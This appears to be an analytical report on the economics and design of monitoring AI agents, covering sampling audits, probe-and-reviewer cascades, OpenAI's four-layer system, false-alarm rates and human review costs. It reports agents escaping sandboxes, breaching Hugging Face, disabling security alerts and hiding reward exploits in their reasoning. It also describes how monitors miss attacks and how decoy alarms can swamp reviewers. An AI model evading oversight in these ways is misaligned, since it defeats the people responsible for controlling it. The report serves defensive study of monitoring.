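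To estimate the total harm, the defender has to correct for the sampling weights. Each harmful action in the sample represents 1/s harmful actions of its type, where s is the sampling rate. Two harmful actions found in traffic sampled at 25% suggest a total of about eight, but one found in traffic sampled at 0.2% suggests about 500 (own arithmetic). A single find in thinly sampled traffic is very weak evidence about the exact total, but a good reason to search the rest of that traffic.

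### Auditing what a monitor passed

A defender with a cascade needs a sample for a different reason, which is to learn how many attacks the cheap monitor let through.

If a share p of passed actions are attacks, a random audit of n of them finds none with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If n audits find no attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that the true share of attacks is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the share is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean audits, and showing that it's below one in a million takes three million. One attack in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

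Even with a low limit on missed attacks, the monitor's recall can be poor. In the worked example, the monitor flagged 80 attacks in a million actions. If 30,000 audits of the rest found nothing, there could still be about 100 missed attacks, and recall could be as low as 44%. Showing that recall is at least 90% would take about 280,000 audits that find no attacks, which is more than a quarter of the traffic. That would cost about $22,000 with the slow reviewer and $840,000 with people at $3 a review (own arithmetic), but an audit by the slow reviewer would count only the attacks it detects.

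Without automated help, people can't read enough transcripts to show that a harm is very rare. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 transcripts a week, chosen as the most concerning cases the automated system finds. This is a sensible use of their time, but it doesn't measure how many harms the system missed. If they instead read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found no harm, they could rule out only a rate above about one in 870 (own arithmetic).

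A developer can estimate a monitor's miss rate from far fewer cases by testing it on synthetic attacks, which are written to resemble what a misaligned agent might do. Because every test case is an attack, 300 catches out of 300 are enough to put the miss rate below 1%. But that limit applies only to attacks like the ones the developer thought to write. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on such tests. It criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

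According to thezvi, Anthropic's second-stage filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discards most of the attacks that the first stage caught. If it keeps 45% of them, a monitor that checks 5% of actions needs 31 harmful actions to have an even chance of alerting a person, up from 14 without the filter (own arithmetic, assuming the 45% figure and a first stage that catches every harmful action it checks). That may be acceptable when an agent keeps repeating the same mistake. For a single harmful action, the filter cuts the chance of an alert from 5% to about 2%.

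## The case for a strong reviewer on every high-risk action

A 5% sample will probably miss a harmful action that happens only once, and a cascade will miss it whenever the cheap monitor fails to flag it. On the most demanding view of monitoring, neither risk is acceptable where one missed action could do great harm, so a capable model should read everything the agent does and the defender should accept the cost.

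In the worked example, putting a probe in front of the slow reviewer cuts the reviewer's compute cost from $80,000 to $4,000 per million actions, but attacks caught fall from 80 to 76 if the probe escalates 95% of them. Removing the probe costs an extra $76,000 and catches four more attacks, at $19,000 each. If only one action in a million were an attack, each extra catch would cost $1.9 million (own arithmetic). That is far too much to spend on catching the deletion of branches that someone can restore, but perhaps not on catching a break-in at another company.

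The argument is stronger for kinds of harm absent from the probe's training data. If the probe escalates only half of the attacks of a new kind, removing the probe doubles the number caught, from 40 to 80, at a cost of $1,900 per extra catch (own arithmetic).

This case assumes that a more capable reviewer catches more, but the evidence is mixed. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than monitors built on Terra or Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI concedes that part of the gap came from tuning the monitoring prompt for Sol, and it published no detection rates. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, got slightly worse results from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from the cheaper Flash.

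### OpenAI's four layers

The internal monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, with human responders behind them.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI sets to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, so it can check whether a user permitted a step that looks alarming in isolation.

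If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent takes over in layer 2. NDTV Profit reports that this agent can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the transcripts from before and after the monitored agent summarised its work, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses two versions. Security investigators look for incidents that need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape, and alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.

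For sensitive work, layer 3 then compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs and records of past incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. This matters because every earlier layer depends on what the agent computed or wrote, and OpenAI says that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. An agent might write that it is reading documentation while it sends data to an outside server. A reviewer that relied on the transcript alone would miss this, but the network log would include the connection.

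OpenAI gives the most attention to internal traffic from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Internal traffic | First check | When an urgent alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Reviewer model | At any hour |
| Codex | Reviewer model | Paging is off |
| Other monitored traffic | Probes, with the reviewer reading what they flag and a random 5% of the rest | Working hours |

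The last column comes from Diario TI, which reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for everything. So although a strong reviewer reads all internal Codex traffic, its most urgent findings don't interrupt anyone.

### The random 5% and the traffic that skips the probes

OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes pass because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample is mainly useful as an audit. If a million actions passed the probes and the reviewer found no attacks in the 50,000 it sampled, the rule of three would put attacks at fewer than about one in 17,000 of the passed actions, not counting any that the reviewer also missed (own arithmetic, treating each sampled item as one action). The sample does little to catch individual attacks. If the probes escalate 95% of attacks,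 sampling 5% of the rest raises the share that reaches the reviewer to only 95.25%.

This audit can be expensive for an efficient cascade. Anthropic's production system for chat escalates 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Auditing a random 5% of the rest would raise the share that the larger classifier reads to 10.2%, nearly doubling the cost (own arithmetic).

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, presumably meaning they would flag most of this traffic anyway. That is plausible, since coding agents constantly run commands and hit permission errors, and some training tasks involve breaking into practice systems.

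The cascade formula, c₁ + e × c₂, explains why a probe like that is useless as a filter. The reviewer alone costs c₂, so a probe that costs c₁ saves money only if the share of actions that the reviewer reads, e, is low enough:

e < 1 − c₁/c₂

Even if the probe is free, the saving can't exceed the share of traffic that the reviewer skips.

| Share the probe flags | Share the reviewer reads, with the random 5% | Reviewer cost saved (own arithmetic) |
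|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 90% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

At 90%, the operator saves less than a tenth of the reviewer's cost and still fails to catch most of the attacks that the probe misses. Few operators would accept that trade-off for their most dangerous traffic. Raising the probe's threshold would restore the saving but let more attacks past the probe.

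### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It estimated that monitoring would require extra compute equal to 20% of the inference compute being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Inference is the computation a model uses to produce its output, as distinct from the computation that updates its weights during training. If a training run spends half its compute on inference, monitoring would add 10% to the run's total compute (this report's calculation, using an assumed share).

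In the worked example, a 20% overhead comes to $4,000 per million actions instead of $80,000. At that price, removing the probe and having the reviewer read everything would cost about $950 for each extra attack caught, by this report's own calculation, and many firms would find that an easy choice.

The figure is surprisingly low compared with that for the reviewer Fayyazi and colleagues measured, which used at least four times as much compute as the agent. Several differences could explain the gap. The agents in their experiment were small, and their reviewer ran on every action, while OpenAI's runs at the end of a turn, which can include many actions. OpenAI also said that in the August version, activation classifiers examined every token first and escalated only what looked concerning. The October version sends two major streams of traffic directly to the reviewer, so the figure may have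 risen since.

OpenAI's total spending on monitoring is unknown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what share of its compute it now monitors, though a spokesperson said customers wouldn't be charged for the monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath in August that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems and to alignment research. The remark, which thezvi quotes, doesn't include an amount, but it does suggest that OpenAI took the compute from other uses while it was also delaying its largest training run.

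### A replay and a live alert

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the agents.

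OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The company already knew what the agents had done, so it could hardly have avoided preparing for that kind of attack. The recorded agents also couldn't change their behaviour in response to the monitors.

An early alert doesn't guarantee an early response. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month before that. A better reviewer might have explained the danger more convincingly, but the agents carried on even though people at OpenAI had read the warning.

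Other evidence suggests that the main failure was a gap in coverage rather than weak monitors. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that guardrails it already used in production would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. It had no such monitors running on those evaluations. Reviewing a random sample of actions might have been enough to catch the attack. If the agents took 200 actions that a monitor could recognise as harmful, which seems a modest guess for an attack lasting more than a day, a 5% sample would almost certainly have included at least one. A 0.2% sample would have had a 33% chance (own arithmetic). The incident is therefore strong evidence for monitoring every high-risk workload, but much weaker evidence for having a strong reviewer read every action in those workloads.

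A real escape in September is better evidence that the system works, because OpenAI didn't know about it in advance. During a training run, a model used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to get out of a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this let the team investigate while the run was still under way.

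The model had nevertheless reached an outside chatbot. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss took 5.8 seconds per action. At that speed, an agent could take about 190 actions in 18 minutes (own arithmetic). We also can't infer much about recall from one success, because OpenAI's account wouldn't include an escape that no monitor noticed.

OpenAI responded by pausing its most advanced training, then resumed it without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's red-teaming agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. Cutting those connections leaves fewer actions that can do serious harm, so it is partly an alternative to reviewing them. But the September model was already supposed to have no internet access, which is a good reason not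 to rely on containment alone.

### From an alert to a stop

The reviewer's speed is only part of the response time. OpenAI is moving towards checking training runs and Codex at least every 30 minutes. High-priority alerts typically reach people within 15 minutes, and under the August rules, teams should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a bad case these delays add up to 75 minutes, enough time for an agent as fast as gpt-oss to take nearly 800 actions (own arithmetic).

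OpenAI's "Control Room" can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a shutdown mechanism into each task.

The largest delays could therefore shrink if software paused the work automatically. Some critical alerts at OpenAI already do this, and the company is building a safeguard that would pause the affected work whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI gave similar advice in guidelines it proposed for the whole industry in September. A reliable automatic pause needs a monitor that rarely raises false alarms, because each false alarm would stop a training run that may use thousands of chips.

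Even a strong reviewer needs to send alerts to people through a channel the agent can't switch off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts.

### Rereading the record

Reading every action can mean reading each one as it happens, together with everything that led up to it, or reading the whole record once when the task ends. For a task of ordinary length, the first costs about a hundred times as much as the second.

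Take a task of T actions, each of which adds n tokens to the record. The first check reads n tokens, the second reads 2n and the last reads T × n. The total is

n + 2n + … + Tn = n × T(T + 1)/2

A single check at the end reads only n × T tokens. For 200 actions of 1,000 tokens each, that is 0.2 million tokens, while checking every action reads 20.1 million. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the single check costs $0.20 and checking every action costs $20.10. If the agent's own work costs two cents an action, or $4 in total, the single check adds 5% and checking every action adds about five times the cost of the work. Doubling the task to 400 actions doubles the cost of the single check but roughly quadruples the cost of checking every action (own arithmetic).

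A defender who reads each action alone can miss harm that lies in the sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI then added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of steps that an agent takes.

Caching removes most of the rereading, but the reviewer still has to consult the stored results, so cached tokens still cost something. The table below assumes that they cost a tenth as much as new ones, and that the reviewer writes 1,800 tokens of reasoning per check, as it did in Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment.

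| When the reviewer checks | Tokens read, no caching | Equivalent with caching | Reasoning tokens written | Most actions taken before a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action | 20.1 million | 2.19 million | 360,000 | 1 |
| After every 20 actions | 1.1 million | 0.29 million | 18,000 | 20 |
| Once at the end | 0.2 million | 0.2 million | 1,800 | 200 |

(All figures are own arithmetic, for 200 actions of 1,000 tokens.)

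Caching doesn't reduce the reasoning the reviewer writes. When the reviewer checks every action, it writes more tokens than the agent's whole record contains, and writing a token generally costs more than reading one. This probably helps explain why caching cut the reviewer's compute by only about half in the experiment. A reviewer that answered in a single word would be much cheaper, but it might be less accurate.

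The middle row looks like the best tradeoff for most work. It requires less than 50% more reading than a single check at the end, and it cuts the number of actions an agent can take before a check from 200 to 20. A check every 30 minutes works on the same principle, though a fast agent can take far more than 20 actions in that time.

Another way to limit the cost is to give the reviewer only the most recent part of the record. If it read at most the last 10,000 tokens after each action, it would read just under two million tokens in total without any caching (own arithmetic). But the reviewer would miss harm that began earlier and looked innocent at every later step. OpenAI's design partly addresses this by letting the investigative agent read the full history, but only after the reviewer has flagged something.

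### Whether the agent should wait

Blocking can prevent a harmful action, but the 33-second reviewer would delay an agent by nearly two hours over a task of 200 actions. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the damage a later check could undo.

Let w be the cost of the delay per action, b the base rate of attacks, r the reviewer's recall and L the average damage from an attack. If an after-the-fact check would still prevent or repair a share u of that damage, blocking is worth the wait when

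b × r × (1 − u) × L > w

In the worked example, an hour of waiting costs $5, so a 33-second wait costs about 4.6 cents. If one action in 10,000 is an attack and the reviewer catches 80% of attacks, blocking pays for itself once the average attack does about $5,700 of damage, assuming a later check could undo 90% of that damage. If a later check could undo none of it, the break-even point falls to about $570 (own arithmetic).

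The argument for reviewing every high-risk action is that one missed action could do great harm, but OpenAI's reviewer mostly works after the fact. If the harm is immediate and permanent, even a very capable reviewer can't prevent it by reading the action at the end of the turn. If the harm builds up over many actions, the reviewer has time to stop it, but reviewing a good sample of actions would also catch it in time. Reviewing every action after the fact is most valuable for attacks that take a few steps and leave some time to respond, such as stealing a password that the owner can change before anyone uses it.

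Blocking only the permanent actions avoids most of the delay. If ten of the 200 actions can't be undone, the agent waits five and a half minutes in total (own arithmetic). But the defender has to recognise those actions before they run, which is easy for a payment or a published file and harder for a script that does several things at once.

Developers have another reason not to block actions during training. Blocking can change whether the agent completes its task and earns its reward, which could teach it to avoid whatever sets off the monitor. OpenAI says it has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. Training can also continue while OpenAI investigates. However, an agent that cheated successfully can still earn its reward,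 so the developer has to correct the behaviour some other way.

OpenAI also points out that blocking actions limits what it can learn about how a model would behave without safeguards. That is a fair point in a sealed test environment, but a poor reason to let an agent with real permissions take those actions.

### Deciding what counts as high risk

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its highest-risk work. The Hugging Face attack began in evaluations, which OpenAI had not included in that category.

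Anthropic made a similar mistake. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, including a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic explained on 31 August that it had widened its coverage after finding that its models had attacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. It built a classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid rewarding a model for evading it.

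This blocking check covers a narrow set of dangers. For broader misbehaviour, Anthropic relies on its expanded offline monitoring. It also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. They found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandbox to reach outside resources, but they did find that models had used configuration errors, without compromising anything outside.

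Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must be told which systems the model may touch, and a violation should end the run. Providing this information adds almost nothing to the cost of monitoring and could improve the monitor considerably. Without it, no reviewer, however capable, can tell a legitimate attack on a practice server from the same attack on a real server, which would be a crime.

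Both companies have responded by treating much more work as high-risk. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, along with most work by somewhat less capable models. A broad rule costs more than a list of dangerous tasks, but nobody has to predict which task will go wrong. The rule still has to work in practice, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

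Full review is harder to provide once customers are using the model. When customers use models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI runs a version of the system on the models' tool use, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. That works if the agent misbehaves, but if the user is the attacker, the warning goes to the wrong person. OpenAI also keeps no data from some customers, under agreements with them, which can leave the reviewer with too little context to judge what it reads.

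## False alarms and the cost of human review

OpenAI's limits on paging its staff suggest that a defender with plenty of compute can still have too few people to review alarms. Whether it does depends on how many alarms reach a person and how many of those are false.

### The share of alarms that are real

At a base rate of b, a monitor with recall r and false-positive rate f flags b × r + (1 − b) × f of all actions, just like the first stage of a cascade. Only the b × r part consists of attacks, so the share of alarms that are real is

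b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If a company's agents perform 10 million actions a day and ten of them are attacks, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches nine attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 1,112 is real. Perfect recall would add one real alarm a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to equal the share of actions that are attacks multiplied by the recall, which is slightly less than one in a million (own arithmetic).

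### What the reviews cost

The cost of human review depends on how long a person spends on each alarm, and estimates vary widely. SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) allows ten minutes for each security alert. Another vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, puts the average investigation at about 75 minutes. The worked example at the start of this report assumed three minutes.

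| Minutes per alarm | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Cost a day at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 63 | $30,000 |
| 10 | 1,670 | 209 | $100,000 |
| 75 | 12,500 | 1,564 | $751,000 |

(All figures are own arithmetic, for 10,009 alarms and an assumed wage.)

At two cents an action, the agents' own work costs $200,000 a day. A monitor with a 10% overhead adds $20,000, less than human review costs even at three minutes per alarm. A probe that reuses existing activations adds a fifth of a cent. The slow reviewer, at eight cents per action, adds $800,000, more than even the 75-minute reviews cost.

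If one review costs h, people cost more than compute when

f × h > m

If a ten-minute review costs $10 (h), a 0.1% false-positive rate adds an average of one cent in review costs per action. Human review then costs more than the monitor itself if the monitor costs less than one cent per action (own arithmetic).

The monetary cost probably understates the problem, because a company can rent chips faster than it can hire 209 qualified reviewers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that security leaders named human capital, including hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff, as the biggest limit on their ability to fund their priorities. Reviewing agents may require even scarcer skills. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank taking on new clients, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

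### Axelsson's calculation

Security researchers met the same problem in intrusion detection, the search of network traffic or computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records belonged to an intrusion. The site had one security officer, who probably had other duties and would tolerate at most about half the alarms being false.

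He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that 50% was generous, because most operators would have stopped trusting the alarm by then.

On these assumptions, the false-positive rate has to be about one in 100,000. At that rate, two in three alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches 70%. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day and about one false alarm a day. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real.

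One person might be able to review 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson worried that this person would learn to ignore them all, including the real ones. Hiring more reviewers solves the workload problem but doesn't make any alarm more likely to be real.

In the test results Axelsson compared, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to what he required, though he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour in general, which might have caught new kinds of attack, fell well short. The 0.4% false-positive rate of the check in Claude Code is 400 times Axelsson's limit, if one tool call counts as one event (own arithmetic).

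### How security teams coped

Far fewer than half of the alarms that security teams received were real. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from the security centre of an American supercomputing institute. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day. Software handled 45% of them automatically, for example by blocking the sender, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day on nothing but alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each one (own arithmetic).

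Successful attacks caused 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts in that period, or about one in 13,000. A single break-in in November 2021 seems to have caused about 1,100 of those (own arithmetic). Failed attacks caused at least 27% of all alerts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detected something the institute had good reason to allow, such as its own scans for weaknesses. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) had already reported, based on interviews, that analysts attribute most of what other people call false positives to benign triggers. More accurate detection won't remove these alerts, because the rules already identify the activity correctly. The detector needs information about what the organisation permits, as does a monitor judging an agent that attacks a practice server.

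Better rules have helped too. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused much more work if they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, meant to catch more, also raised the workload. Rules designed to avoid these problems reduced the workload at a working security centre without losing coverage.

Centres also merge alerts. If one attacker scans 200 machines, the supercomputing institute's software records one alert instead of 200. But the merged alert omits the list of machines, so Yang and colleagues could identify the targets for only about half the alerts and had to search much larger connection logs for the rest.

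Merging false alarms from the same task would help an AI company much only if the alarms come in clusters. Ten million actions make up 50,000 tasks of 200 actions each. If the 10,000 false alarms fall at random, they affect about 9,100 tasks, and merging saves less than a tenth of the reviews. If they come in groups of ten, each from one confused agent on a single task, a person has only 1,000 tasks to review (own arithmetic).

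False positives remain a common complaint. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named them as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. SANS Institute reports that two-thirds of security teams can't keep up with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Monitoring that raises many false alarms can still miss real attacks. Four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against network alerts had raised none.

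### How well people judge alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports the kind of experiment that Axelsson couldn't find. Volunteers at an American university judged 50 alarms about logins from two cities too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time between logins. One group's alarms were 50% false, and the other's were 86% false.

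Both groups recognised about 85% of the real alarms. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group (all medians). Most of that gap arises because the group with more false alarms had so few real ones to find. Even if it had been exactly as accurate as the other group, only about 39% of the alarms it escalated would have been real (own arithmetic). The extra time is better evidence that false alarms make people work worse.

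The volunteers didn't miss significantly more attacks, which is mildly encouraging. But they worked for less than an hour, and a reviewer in the AI example would face 99.9% false alarms, not 86%.

Professionals make mistakes too. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports that 12 employees of a security centre judged 83% of alarms from their own workplace correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. If reviewers were right 83% of the time about both real and false alarms, they would pass on seven or eight of the nine real alarms in the AI example, along with 1,700 false ones (own arithmetic). Someone more senior would then have to review them all.

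### OpenAI's alert counts

The best AI evidence suggests the opposite. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour on purpose. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity level.

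If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 100 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 100,000 sessions, and these alerts came to about seven a day. Even at 75 minutes each, reviewing them all would have cost $75,000. Belenky and colleagues gave a price of roughly one cent per session for GPT-5.4. At that price, reading 20 million sessions would have cost $200,000 (own arithmetic), so compute was probably the larger expense in this case.

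A low alert count can mean that few sessions were harmful or that the monitor missed most of the harmful ones. If 200 of the alerts were real, there could have been 222 harmful sessions at 90% recall or 2,000 at 10% (own arithmetic). OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. That is reassuring about conspicuous problems, but it is very little evidence of recall on attacks that nobody reported, which matter most.

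The absence of top-level alerts also applies only to the traffic OpenAI monitored, which didn't include evaluations like those behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Handing the review to agents

A defender can have another model investigate each alarm before a person sees it, as OpenAI does. Suppose each investigation costs 50 cents, and the investigating agent passes on 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones. In the AI example, the investigations cost about $5,000 a day, and people receive eight real alarms and 100 false ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing those alarms takes 18 hours and costs $1,100. The daily total falls from $100,000 to about $6,100, most of it for compute. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and use invented inputs.

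There is some evidence that filtering on this scale is possible. Roelofs et al. (2024) added a second automated layer to filter alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. This layer detected all 592 known attacks with two false positives. That total presumably excludes attacks the company never discovered.

Ordinary security teams report much smaller gains. Prophet Security found that AI users cut investigation time by about a third on average, from 75 minutes to roughly 50. The company sells AI tools for this work, so it had little reason to understate the benefit.

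The invented 1% could easily be too low, because the investigator sees only actions that another model already found suspicious. If both models tend to flag the same harmless actions, the investigator might pass on 30% of the false alarms, leaving people with 3,000 to review each day at a daily cost of $30,000 (own arithmetic). The two models can also miss the same real attacks, which is a reason to give the investigator outside evidence such as network logs, as OpenAI does for sensitive work.

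Stricter filtering also discards real alarms. If the investigator filtered as strictly as Anthropic's second stage and passed on 45% of attacks, people in the AI example would get 54 false alarms a day and only four of the nine real ones (own arithmetic).

Someone still has to act on the real alarms. At the supercomputing institute, investigating a successful attack took 53 days on average, and 65% of attacks needed at least two analysts. Nine such cases a day would mean about 480 open investigations at any time (own arithmetic). Most harmful agent actions should be much easier to handle. Restoring a deleted branch, for example, takes minutes, but a stolen password might require a long search for everything the thief did with it.

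People also need enough expertise to disagree with the investigator. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". He found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### Harmless work refused

If a monitor blocks actions, its false alarms interrupt users' work even when nobody reviews them. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a task with 200 checked actions has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. At Claude Code's rate of 0.4%, the chance is 55% (own arithmetic). Chat users are affected less often, since Anthropic's production classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of traffic.

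After a false block, the agent usually finds another way, at a cost of a few cents. But if 5% of the 10,000 false blocks in the AI example each waste half an hour of a user's time, valued at $60 an hour, the loss is $15,000 a day, three-quarters of the $20,000 cost of a monitor with a 10% overhead (our arithmetic, with invented inputs). This loss doesn't appear in the monitoring budget, so a company could easily overlook it until customers leave.

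The share of organisations with fully automated responses to threats fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Lemon thinks this is probably because organisations are wary of false positives and of disrupting their business.

### How the four views fare

Human review makes the pessimistic cost ratio worse, because each check costs m + f × h. If the monitor costs $0.002 per action (m), the false-positive rate is 0.1% (f) and a review costs $10 (h), the total is $0.012 per action, six times the compute cost alone. An attacker can also raise false alarms deliberately. A suspicious but harmless request might cost five cents to send and $10 to review, so $300 would buy 6,000 decoys and take up 1,000 hours of reviewers' time (own arithmetic). Grouping alarms by account and banning the worst offenders would make this attack less effective, but cheaper compute for the first monitor wouldn't.

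Cheap probes are somewhat less attractive here, because even a free first check would leave the $100,000 review bill unchanged. Cascades do better because an investigating agent can be added as another stage, and it saves far more money by replacing human reviewers than by replacing compute.

Sampling lets a defender match the number of alarms to its number of reviewers. Checking 5% of actions in the AI example produces about 500 false alarms a day, enough work for ten people, but catches only about one attack every two days (own arithmetic).

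A strong reviewer on every action could recover some of its cost by raising fewer false alarms. In the AI example, it would cost $40,000 a day at OpenAI's 20% overhead, and would break even against a nearly free probe if it eliminated 40% of the false alarms. At eight cents per action, it would cost $800,000 a day, more than eliminating every false alarm would save (own arithmetic, assuming ten-minute reviews).

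Developers could largely settle whether compute or human review costs more by publishing how many alarms per million actions reach a person, how long each review takes, and the monitor's recall. A monitor that costs $0.002 per action costs $2,000 per million actions, the same as 200 reviews at $10 each (own arithmetic). OpenAI's March figures imply at most 50 moderate alerts per million sessions, well below that number. To show that the alert count is low because the monitor is good, OpenAI would also have to plant realistic attacks in live traffic without warning the reviewers, and publish the share they caught.

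## Which compute advantages a defender can spend on monitoring

A large AI developer can easily have a thousand times as much compute as the people attacking it. How much this advantage helps against any one attack depends on when the developer uses the compute.

### One budget, three kinds of spending

Training a better monitor costs a fixed sum F. If the monitor then judges N actions, training adds F/N to the cost of each. Running the monitor costs m for every action. A long investigation costs v, but the defender pays for it only on the share e of actions that raise an alarm. The total per action is

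F/N + m + e × v

The company in the last section ran 10 million agent actions a day, ten of them attacks, and its monitor raised about 10,000 alarms. Suppose the company has $20,000 a day for monitoring, a tenth of what the agents' work costs, and splits the money like this.

| Spending | Cost a day | What it pays for | If traffic doubles | If the false-positive rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
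| One-time | $4,000 | $1.46 million of training a year | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Per action | $6,000 | $0.0006 per check | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| On alert | $10,000 | $1 per alarm | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | | $36,000 | $30,000 |

(All figures are own arithmetic, with an invented split.)

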